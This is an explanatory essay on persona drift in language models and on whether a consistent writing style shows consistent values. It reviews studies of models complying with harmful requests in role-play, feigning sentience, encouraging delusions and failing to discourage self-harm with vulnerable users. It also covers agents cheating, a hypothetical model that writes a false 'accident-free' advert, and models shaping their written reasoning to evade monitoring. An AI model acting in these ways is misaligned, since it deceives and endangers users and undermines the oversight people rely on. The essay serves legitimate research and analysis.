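The first studies of drift looked at personas assigned by a system prompt. In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues found that models departed significantly from such instructions in as few as eight rounds of conversation. They suspected the cause was "attention decay", which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes as the growing conversation gradually outweighing the system prompt. Yan and colleagues found in the same year that models forgot users' instructions over a conversation and returned to their default way of answering. This kind of drift often leads towards the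 Assistant, and researchers have more recently studied when models drift away from it.

### Finding the Assistant among 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift inside three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They first located the Assistant among the characters a model can play. With help from Claude, they listed 275 roles, from editor and jester to ghost and whale, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, each model answered the same 240 questions, including one about people who take credit for others' work. That made 1,200 answers per role, and the models also gave 1,200 answers as themselves.

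A judge model picked out the answers in which the model had taken on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations in a middle layer of the network over all the tokens in those answers. This average is a *role vector*, a list of thousands of numbers that represents, for example, the model being a jester. Some roles have two vectors because the researchers separated full performances from partial ones, in which the model still called itself an AI.

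Next they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction had bards, ghosts and similar characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along it were similar across models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was 3% of the way in from the evaluators' end. On the next nine components it was somewhere in the middle.

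Lu and colleagues then defined a direction that measures resemblance to the Assistant more directly:

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default Assistant − average of the role vectors

A reply's *projection* onto the axis is how far its activations lie along that direction. Suppose a network had only two activations, which averaged (5, 1) for the Assistant and (1, −2) for the other roles. The axis would be the difference, (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. A reply with activations (x, y) would have a projection of 0.8x + 0.6y.

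| Invented reply | Activations | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Average Assistant reply | (5, 1) | 4.6 |
| Assistant helping with a spreadsheet | (4, 2) | 4.4 |
| Model playing an angel | (2, −1) | 1.0 |
| Model playing a demon | (−0.4, 2.2) | 1.0 |
| Average role-playing reply | (1, −2) | −0.4 |

The angel and the demon have the same projection, although their activations are very different. A real network has thousands of dimensions, so characters that are equally unlike the Assistant can differ from each other in far more ways.

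### Conversations that cause drift

To see when models drift, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. They repeated this with three different models as the user. The chat models mostly stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing conversations. They drifted much further when the user talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussed the nature of AI. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, and Llama drifted most in philosophical ones.

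Real users might cause less drift. The simulated users were told to aim at "evoking interesting persona behavior", and one of the philosophical ones was a media artist who treated conversations as collaborative world-building. A real user who wonders whether ChatGPT is conscious would probably write more plainly.

The researchers also grouped the messages that came before the highest and lowest projections. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model near the Assistant. Messages that pressed it to reflect on itself or describe its experiences moved it away, as did emotional confessions and requests for a particular authorial voice. A user who wants a paragraph to sound rougher and more ironic is asking only for different prose, so if that request lowers the projection, the axis must partly measure voice.

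Lu and colleagues then tried to predict each reply's position on the axis, and its change since the model's previous reply, from the user's latest message. Their predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² = 0.53–0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change (R² = 0.10). This fits audience design better than a steady drift that continues regardless of what the user writes.

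It is weaker evidence against the influence of earlier messages than it seems, though. The change is the difference between two positions:

change = position after the latest message − position after the previous message

Even if each position depended only on the message just before it, the change from one position to the next would depend on two messages, and the prediction used only one. The analysis also pooled all four subjects, so a message that only revealed whether the conversation was about code or grief would predict much of the position, as would any earlier message from the same conversation.

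One of the researchers' case studies suggests that earlier messages do matter. They prompted Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its projection fell. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, while ordinary requests for explanations raised it. After enough of these requests, Qwen returned to the Assistant's usual range. It had consistently complied with earlier requests for illegal help, but it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs. Its conduct became safer as the conversation returned to familiar, practical talk, although nobody had told it to drop the role.

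A model's voice can also drift when it talks to another model instead of a human. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies settled into a range of style and content characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Models that debated a different model moved towards their partner's style and content, some more than others. Claude Haiku changed less than its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

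### Manner and character at the far end

Lu and colleagues repeated their mapping with 240 character traits instead of roles. The table shows the five traits whose vectors were most and least similar to each model's default Assistant.

| Model | Most similar | Least similar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | Poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganised |
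| Qwen | Pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | Flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy |
| Llama | Strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | Edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

"Poetic" and "sarcastic" describe a manner of speaking, "petty" and "impulsive" describe character, and "flippant" could describe either. These vectors, like the sycophancy vector, come from answers that differ in both tone and content, so they can't separate manner from character.

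Pushing a model's activations away from the Assistant also changed both who it claimed to be and how it wrote. Prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. When pushed, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Gemma, in the role of a judge, announced "I am the gavel". With a strong enough push, both Gemma and Llama wrote mystical, theatrical prose. Alex Carter's work history is false, so in this case Qwen lost some of its truthfulness along with its usual voice.

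The link with harmful conduct is weaker. Lu and colleagues gave each model 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions each, and used the projection of every reply to measure its distance from the Assistant. They followed each reply with 440 harmful requests, one at a time, and counted how often the model complied. Distance from the Assistant had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers, so it accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation (the square of the correlation).

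The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. A projection near the Assistant end was therefore a fairly reliable sign of safe answers, while a low projection could mean that the model had become dangerous or merely odd. This is what we would expect from the persona selection model, since the characters who don't talk like an assistant include both good and bad people.

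Some of the Assistant's habits also persist when its voice changes. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the small model Gemma 3 4B speaking as itself and as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for all five speakers. Other features affected tone, for example by making replies more childlike or gritty, and different characters had different tone features active. So the dog could sound nothing like the Assistant and still tend to comfort people as the Assistant does. When Gemma wrote stories instead of speaking as a character, most of the Assistant's features were inactive.

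Danilov and colleagues found two features that moved the model between a detached assistant and an immersed performer, but none that changed only the Assistant's manner. The more influential of the two was active in 4.3% of samples in which Gemma spoke as itself, but in 23% of those where the user expressed stress. When users expressed stress, Gemma sometimes immediately became theatrical and added stage directions, whereas Llama 3.1 drifted into the same state over several turns. This is evidence that a user's emotions can change a model's register without any request for role-play, though the experiment used small models and deliberately emotional messages.

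A model's preferences can influence even what it writes as the user. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) found that several families of open models favoured harmless tasks over harmful ones when predicting the user's words, much as Claude did in the coin-flip experiment. The preference was weak or absent in base models and grew with model size. A model may therefore keep this preference even after it stops sounding like the Assistant, though role-play prompts can still override such preferences and elicit harmful answers.

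### Limiting movement along the axis

If leaving the Assistant's region makes harmful answers more likely, keeping a model there should reduce them. Lu and colleagues tested this with *activation capping*, which sets a minimum projection. Whenever a reply's projection falls below the threshold, the method adjusts the activations while the model is writing:

new activations = old activations + axis × (threshold − projection)

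In the two-number example, the axis has a length of 1. Capping with a threshold of 3 changes the angel's activations from (2, −1) to (3.6, 0.2) and the demon's from (−0.4, 2.2) to (1.2, 3.4). Both now have a projection of 3 onto the axis, but the difference between them is unchanged. Capping at one layer therefore makes the demon more like the Assistant but no more like the angel. In a real network, later layers process the adjusted activations, so the effect on the final reply can be larger or smaller than this arithmetic suggests.

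The researchers set the threshold at roughly the Assistant's average projection and capped several layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested the method on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a role likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to such prompts between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of request without a role. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, the two models for which Lu and colleagues report capping results. Anthropic, which supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its own summary.

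Overall performance did not fall on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the researchers used these same tests and harmful prompts to choose the best of many settings, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones. A reduction of 60% would still leave harmful answers in about 26% to 35% of cases, far above the rate without a role.

The result shows that the axis measures more than tone, because changing activations along it also changed what the models would do. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still played the broker, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused to help.

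Capping also helped Qwen stay truthful in another simulated conversation, in which a user came to believe they were awakening an AI's mind. Without capping, Qwen hedged at first, then drifted and told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real". With capping, it kept hedging and didn't encourage the delusion. The hedges mattered because they expressed a justified doubt, which the uncapped model gave up under pressure from the user.

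It is harder to say whether capping gives a model good values, because it holds the model near the character that post-training produced, including its faults. In most of the models Shah and colleagues tested, the default assistant agreed with users more often than the average persona did, so capping wouldn't necessarily cure sycophancy. Lu and colleagues didn't count linguistic features before and after capping, so nobody can tell how much of the assistant register returned along with the safer conduct, or whether a model could keep a poetic voice and still refuse.

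### Long coding sessions and newer models

The three models Lu and colleagues tested were already behind the best available at publication, and none used step-by-step reasoning. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 57 real work sessions, mostly programming, between people and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The longest had 2,484 user messages. At several points in each session, the researchers copied the conversation so far and asked an unrelated question in the copy, which left the original undisturbed. They asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

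A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant.

drift gap = average rating after filler − average rating after the real session

When asked for its favourite programming language after the filler, for instance, one model said it had no preferences and scored a 3. After the real session, it chose Python and scored a 0.

The researchers tested 23 models on one long Claude Code session, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while the older Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap, at 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. So newer models don't all have steadier voices. But the other companies' models were continuing a transcript that Claude had written, so their results partly reflect how readily they pick up another model's style.

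The size of the effect also depends on the judge. The main judge's scores gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165 over all 57 sessions, but five judges disagreed about whether the gap was positive. They agreed better on which models drifted more. In the single long session, counting features such as hedges, expressive phrases and line breaks also separated drifted answers from ordinary ones without a judge.

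The models changed mainly in register and stated preferences. They still answered questions about their identity much as an assistant would. An experienced programming partner might also choose Python, and that choice harms nobody. The questions didn't set one aim against another, so the answers reveal little about which values the models put first.

Tests of the models' behavior gave mixed results. When the models continued the same programming task, the real session helped them specify their next action more accurately, probably because it contained useful details. In ordinary chat, though, the four Claude models tested often added chatty text when told to reply with only a single command.

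Ding and colleagues restored the usual register by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminds the model it is an AI and says it has no aesthetic preferences. The judge gave high ratings to answers that disclaimed preferences, so the model may have scored well simply by following the reminder. Repeating other instructions worked equally well, which also suggests that the exchange doesn't specifically repair a persona.

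These findings seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose models stayed near the Assistant while discussing code. But Lu and colleagues measured activations during short coding conversations, while Ding and colleagues rated answers to unrelated questions asked after long coding conversations. When Ding and colleagues pushed a model's activations along one axis, the ratings of its answers didn't recover. The two teams may be using "persona drift" for different changes.

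The drift in coding sessions was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had similar effects. The models seem to have adapted quickly to the general style of a coding session.

### Long conversations with vulnerable users

Length appears to matter more in emotional conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The chatbots falsely presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80%. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Researchers can't tell from the logs whether long conversations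 caused these messages or the messages kept people talking, and the study included only users who had reported harm.

A follow-up experiment, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), came closer to isolating the effect of conversation length. The researchers took 589 excerpts from such logs and had newer models write the next reply to each of the user's messages. They scored these replies but never added them to the conversation, so every model responded to the same history. In a separate test, they put up to 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before the excerpt. With these messages added, models failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0% without them.

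The user's latest message was the same whether the history was shorter or longer, so Lu and colleagues' finding about latest messages can't fully explain the effect. Some of it could come from imitation, since the earlier messages often contained the same bad behaviour. The researchers adjusted for how common that behaviour was and still found that 100 extra messages raised relationship-building replies, such as declarations of affection, by about 6 percentage points and delusional replies by about 4. Replies that discouraged harm fell by about 4 points.

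The extra messages had no clear effect on sycophancy, even though it was common in the original logs. If drift were a move towards one generally worse character, sycophancy should probably have increased too. The newer models also behaved badly in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies 15.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o on the same excerpts. Among Claude models, relationship-building replies were about twice as common in Opus 4.7 (27.0%) as in the smaller Haiku 4.5 (13.6%). Moore and colleagues didn't measure activations or register, so we don't know whether the models that behaved worst had also moved furthest from the Assistant's usual voice.

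## What a consistent style does and does not show about values

Users see a chat model's style in every reply, but they learn about its priorities only when two aims conflict, which may not happen for weeks. Until then, they may take a steady voice as a sign of steady priorities. The more common steady voices are among models with unsteady priorities, the weaker that evidence is.

### How far a steady voice should change a belief

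Bayes' rule describes how an observer should reason as well as how training might change a model. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a model's values are steady divided by the probability that they aren't:

likelihood ratio = P(steady style | steady values) ÷ P(steady style | unsteady values)

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If the ratio is 1, a steady style is no evidence of the model's values, even if the model has sounded the same in every conversation.

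Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1, that the values are steady. The table shows two cases with invented numbers.

| | Chance of a steady style if values are steady | Chance if they are not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after seeing a steady style | Belief after seeing the style change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the style directly | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
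| Nobody trained the style | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Developers train the assistant register directly, so nearly every chat model ends up courteous and tidy, even one that prioritizes accuracy with some users and flattery with others. A consistent style therefore raises an observer's confidence that a model's values are consistent by about one percentage point.

People usually judge each other in situations closer to the untrained case. If a woman writes equally frankly to her bank, her landlord and her sister, and nobody pays her to, she probably cares about being frank. Someone who cared about it only when it was convenient would be less frank in one of the letters. Cameron's call-centre operators are an exception, because their managers designed their manner and checked it.

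The last column is less obvious. Training has made breaks in the voice rare, but in this example they are still twice as common among models with unsteady values (0.10 against 0.05). One break therefore lowers the observer's belief that the model's values are steady from 0.5 to 0.33, a much larger change than a steady voice produces. Someone monitoring a chat model may learn more from a few breaks than from thousands of replies in its usual voice. Lu and colleagues' results with the Assistant Axis are consistent with this, although many of the characters far from the Assistant were harmless.

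Twenty conversations in the trained style are weaker evidence than 20 independent observations, which would multiply the odds by about 2.95 and raise the belief to 0.75. The same training produced the voice in all 20 conversations, so after the first few the observer is mostly confirming that the training worked.

All these numbers are guesses. To estimate the real ratio, researchers would need to measure the priorities of many models separately from their style, and then check how many of the models with unsteady priorities still have a consistent style.

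### Four combinations of style and values

Suppose someone is selling a car that had a serious crash, and asks a chat model for an advertisement that calls it "accident-free". The seller will post whatever the model writes, so pleasing the seller conflicts with being honest with buyers. Each row of the table describes a different model.

| Style | Values | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | The model politely declines and suggests "professionally repaired after a collision". The seller complains that buyers never check. The model sympathises, in the same polite prose, and keeps the collision in. |
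| Steady | Varying | The model gives the same polite first answer. After the complaint, it thanks the seller for explaining and supplies a neat advertisement for an "accident-free" car. |
| Varying | Steady | The seller switches to asking for a market trader's patter. The model writes, "She's had a knock, my love, but she's mended beautiful", and keeps the knock in when the seller complains. |
| Varying | Varying | In ordinary prose, the model refuses to hide the crash. When the seller asks for the patter, it writes, "Never had a scratch on her!" |

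The two polite models differ in whether they keep the crash in the advertisement, and so do the two that can do the patter. An observer who counted linguistic features would miss both differences.

Earlier experiments contain examples of the less familiar combinations of style and values. O'Brien and colleagues' Shakespearean model gave much more harmful advice when a token appeared in its prompt, while its style hardly changed. In Lu and colleagues' insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen kept playing a shady broker but suggested legal alternatives.

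A model that wrote "accident-free" for every seller would also have steady values, but bad ones. Even if a consistent voice were excellent evidence of consistent priorities, an observer would still have to find out what those priorities were.

### Why a change of register makes a better test

A model that is honest in the assistant register may prioritize honesty in general, or training may have tied its honesty to that register, making it less honest when it writes in another voice. More tests in ordinary assistant prose can't distinguish between these explanations. For example, if both make an honest reply 95% likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every test, no matter how many are run.

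The market trader's patter is more informative. Suppose a model that is honest in general would keep the crash in the patter 90% of the time, and a model whose honesty depends on the register would do so 40% of the time. One honest piece of patter then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.40 = 2.25, which raises the observer's belief that the model is honest in general from 0.5 to 0.69. A second honest answer in another unfamiliar register, such as a rap, would raise it to 0.84 if the tests were independent. So staying honest while changing voice is better evidence of steady values than staying honest in polite prose throughout.

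A developer may have trained the model on honest market traders, in which case passing the test in that voice shows little about voices the training left out. A failure can also be ambiguous, because traders are known to exaggerate and the seller asked for a trader's voice. If a language model marks the answers, its bias against rough language could lead it to report a change of values when only the tone has changed.

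### Values across topics, personas and languages

Researchers usually give a model every question on a questionnaire in much the same minimal setting, such as a multiple-choice form. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač and colleagues (2024) varied the setting by simulating conversations on different topics. They measured the values the models expressed in each conversation, using a standard psychology questionnaire (the PVQ) and three behavioural tasks. They tested the models both as themselves and playing members of two simulated populations.

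The Mixtral, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and Qwen model families consistently changed their answers less between topics than Llama 2 and Phi did.

*Rank-order stability* measures whether a group of characters keeps the same order on a value from one conversation to the next. If a monk cares more about tradition than a pop star does in a conversation about chess, the monk should still care more in a conversation about grammar. Models that played personas had low rank-order stability, and it fell further as conversations got longer.

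These are old models, and a model that plays a monk badly may still have steady priorities of its own. Still, the topic of a conversation shouldn't affect how much a monk values tradition. The result suggests that a persona's values, measured once in one setting, may not hold in others.

Researchers could also usefully vary the language, which changes the register a great deal. Milička and colleagues found that models' Czech differs from human Czech far more than their English differs from human English, so a model that answers the same dilemma in both languages writes in two rather different voices. If it kept the crash in both the Czech and English advertisements, its honesty would probably not depend on English assistant prose. A difference between the languages would be harder to interpret, because translation can make a lie sound more or less serious, and a model with weaker Czech might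 misunderstand the request. Researchers could reduce this problem by first having the model explain each dilemma in its own words, then counting only those it understood in both languages.

### Stated values and choices

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the economic terms *stated* and *revealed* preferences to the values a language model states and the priorities its choices show.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares the two in ten models, with 47 human participants for reference. On a 40-item version of the PVQ, the models generally rated self-direction, benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) high, and power, achievement and tradition low. Gemini was the exception, with answers that had an average correlation of 0.70 with the other models', while every other pair of models was above 0.85.

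The models then made decisions in 3,000 real-world dilemmas, and every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 to 1.00. But for both the models and the people, decisions only weakly matched the values on the questionnaire.

Correlations that high probably compare overall profiles, such as how often each model favoured benevolence, and models with similar profiles can still disagree on many individual dilemmas. Two models that each put honesty first in 70 of 100 dilemmas might make the same choice in as few as 40. Even so, the results give reason to doubt judgments of a model based on how it talks about itself. The models' choices followed a clear and widely shared pattern, but their own accounts of their values were a poor guide to it.

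How poorly a model's answers to general questions about its values match its choices in concrete scenarios depends partly on the test. Most earlier studies made models choose between two options, which makes indifference look like a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also tested models with a neutral option. When the general questions included one, weak preferences dropped out, and the remaining ranking matched the models' forced choices in concrete scenarios much better. But when the concrete scenarios included one, many models kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

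"Depends" is a very natural answer in the assistant register. A model that gives it may have no preference, or it may have learned that good answers to difficult questions are qualified. A test that accepts the answer therefore measures style and priorities together. An agent that has to free up storage space can stop and ask for instructions, but if it doesn't, it has to choose whether to delete a file.

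The same researchers also put a model's own ranking of 16 values into the prompt before it chose. This didn't reliably make its choices match the ranking.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives observers another text to check. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) scores ten values in a model's statement of what it values, in its reasoning, and in dialogue written with and without that reasoning. A value "survives" if it appears in the reasoning and then in the dialogue. A value that appears only in the reasoning is a case of "suppression", and one that appears only in the dialogue is a case of "emergence". For example, it would be suppression if a model writing an advertisement for a crashed car mentioned the buyer's safety in its reasoning but left the crash out of the advertisement.

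Comparisons like this depend on the reasoning being a fair record of what influenced the answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has been tracking whether that and other conditions for monitoring models still hold. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of these conditions are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models are better than earlier ones at controlling what their written reasoning shows when testers tell them to, though they struggle to do so when the reasoning is very long.

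These models were following instructions, so the finding shows what they can do but not how often they do it unprompted. Even so, the better a model can control its reasoning, the more likely it is that a model with bad priorities could produce reassuring reasoning, which makes such reasoning weaker evidence of good priorities.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI aim for

Both companies' published documents on model behavior treat tone as more adaptable than values. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude's character and values to stay "fundamentally stable" whether it is helping with fiction, philosophy, technical problems or someone's distress. Its tone can be playful in casual conversation and precise in technical discussion. Anthropic compares this to people who keep the same nature while adjusting their style to whoever they are talking to, which is close to Bell's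 idea of audience design. For the car advertisement, this means Anthropic wants a model that can write sales patter and still mention the crash.

One reason Anthropic gives for wanting Claude to have a stable identity is that it believes such stability is "likely to correlate with positive character traits more generally". That may well be true of models trained for both stability and good character. It is doubtful as a general rule, because whatever helps a good persona resist manipulation could also help a bad one resist correction.

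The constitution also gives a reason not to read too much into a calm voice. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to mask emotions it may have, but it does want Claude to follow professional norms, which might mean not mentioning minor reactions unless someone asks. So a calm reply in a work conversation is to be expected whether or not Claude had a minor reaction.

Claude's own assurances about its values have a similar weakness. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and expects it to shape Claude's behaviour directly, so a Claude model would probably describe its values as stable even if they weren't. Anthropic also predicts in the constitution that some aspects of Claude's character "will not fit the vision" it describes.

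OpenAI makes its assistant's tone easier to change than its truthfulness. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) lists style among the "guidelines", which a user can override implicitly. For example, a request to speak like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing even if the user never mentions swearing. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, explains that truthfulness and objectivity change only when someone explicitly asks, and shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". Only hard rules, such as those against contributing to catastrophic harm, apply regardless of what users or app developers write.

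So truthfulness was not quite a fixed value in this scheme, because a user could ask for a one-sided case for a flat Earth and get one. A friendly conversation could make the model chattier, but if it made the model start agreeing with a flat-earther, the model would be malfunctioning.

OpenAI announced the current version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the spec's five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports from the company's list of changes that OpenAI also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, which should now follow users' preferences more closely. The model is now called "GPT"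 instead of "the assistant", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the changes in detail but finds the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

If OpenAI's training follows the new document, a steady voice could become slightly better evidence of steady values than it was. If GPT models still used the same voice with teenagers, lawyers and poets after the company had stopped asking for a house style, something else would have to explain it. Steady values could, but so could the raters' tastes and habits left over from earlier training data, so the likelihood ratio would probably still be closer to 1 than to 3.

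OpenAI warns that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

### If a model's values were nothing but its stances

The argument so far treats stances as evidence of values. Someone could reply that for a system that produces text, a stable pattern of stances is all that values could be. When people say a colleague values honesty, they mean roughly that she is honest across situations, and they learned this by stance accretion, watching her take the same sort of position for years. If a model takes honest positions just as reliably, it seems odd to insist that it might not really value honesty, as though its values had to be listed separately somewhere in the network.

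This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that values must be hidden inside the model, since priorities that show in choices are also a pattern in behaviour. But it does little to support inferring values from style, because a stance is more than a tone. The polite model that gave in to the car seller kept the same manner while its stance towards the truth shifted. An observer could establish that a pattern of stances was stable only by seeing it persist through complaints, changes of register and conflicts between aims, which is the same evidence that everyone else needs.

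Agents are a harder test because they take actions as well as describe them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines 200 runs by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in a *grid world*, a simple environment of squares in which the researchers know the best move from every position. At each of 3,194 steps, the model wrote its reasoning and then chose a move. In three failures that the paper uses as illustrations, the model correctly wrote that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction anyway.

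The researchers also estimated from the model's activations which positions it preferred, and used these estimates to predict its moves. The predictions were right 29.2% of the time with activations from before the reasoning and 45.2% with activations from just after it. The same kind of estimate worked considerably better when they fitted it to the best available moves instead of the model's own. So the network seems to have contained useful information about where to go that it didn't always use.

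This experiment shows that a model's choice may not match what the model writes about it, even when the two are only a few words apart. It can't show that a model's real priorities differ from its stated ones, because walking into a wall is a failure of competence and no aims were in conflict.

Cheating is more relevant because it involves conflicting aims. Cheating rates varied greatly between the agents in Gray Swan's tests, whereas the ten models in *Knowing But Not Doing* made almost identical written decisions. The two studies used different sets of models, and cheating also depends on how hard the tasks are. But if written decisions fully reflected a model's values, such a wide spread in conduct would be surprising. Researchers could test this by giving the same models written dilemmas about shared storage and then real storage to manage.

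A defender of the reply can include actions in the pattern, since a command to delete a file is also text. That version is much harder to dispute. It also means that a large part of an agent's values is in command logs and file systems, where few users look and there is hardly any voice to judge by.
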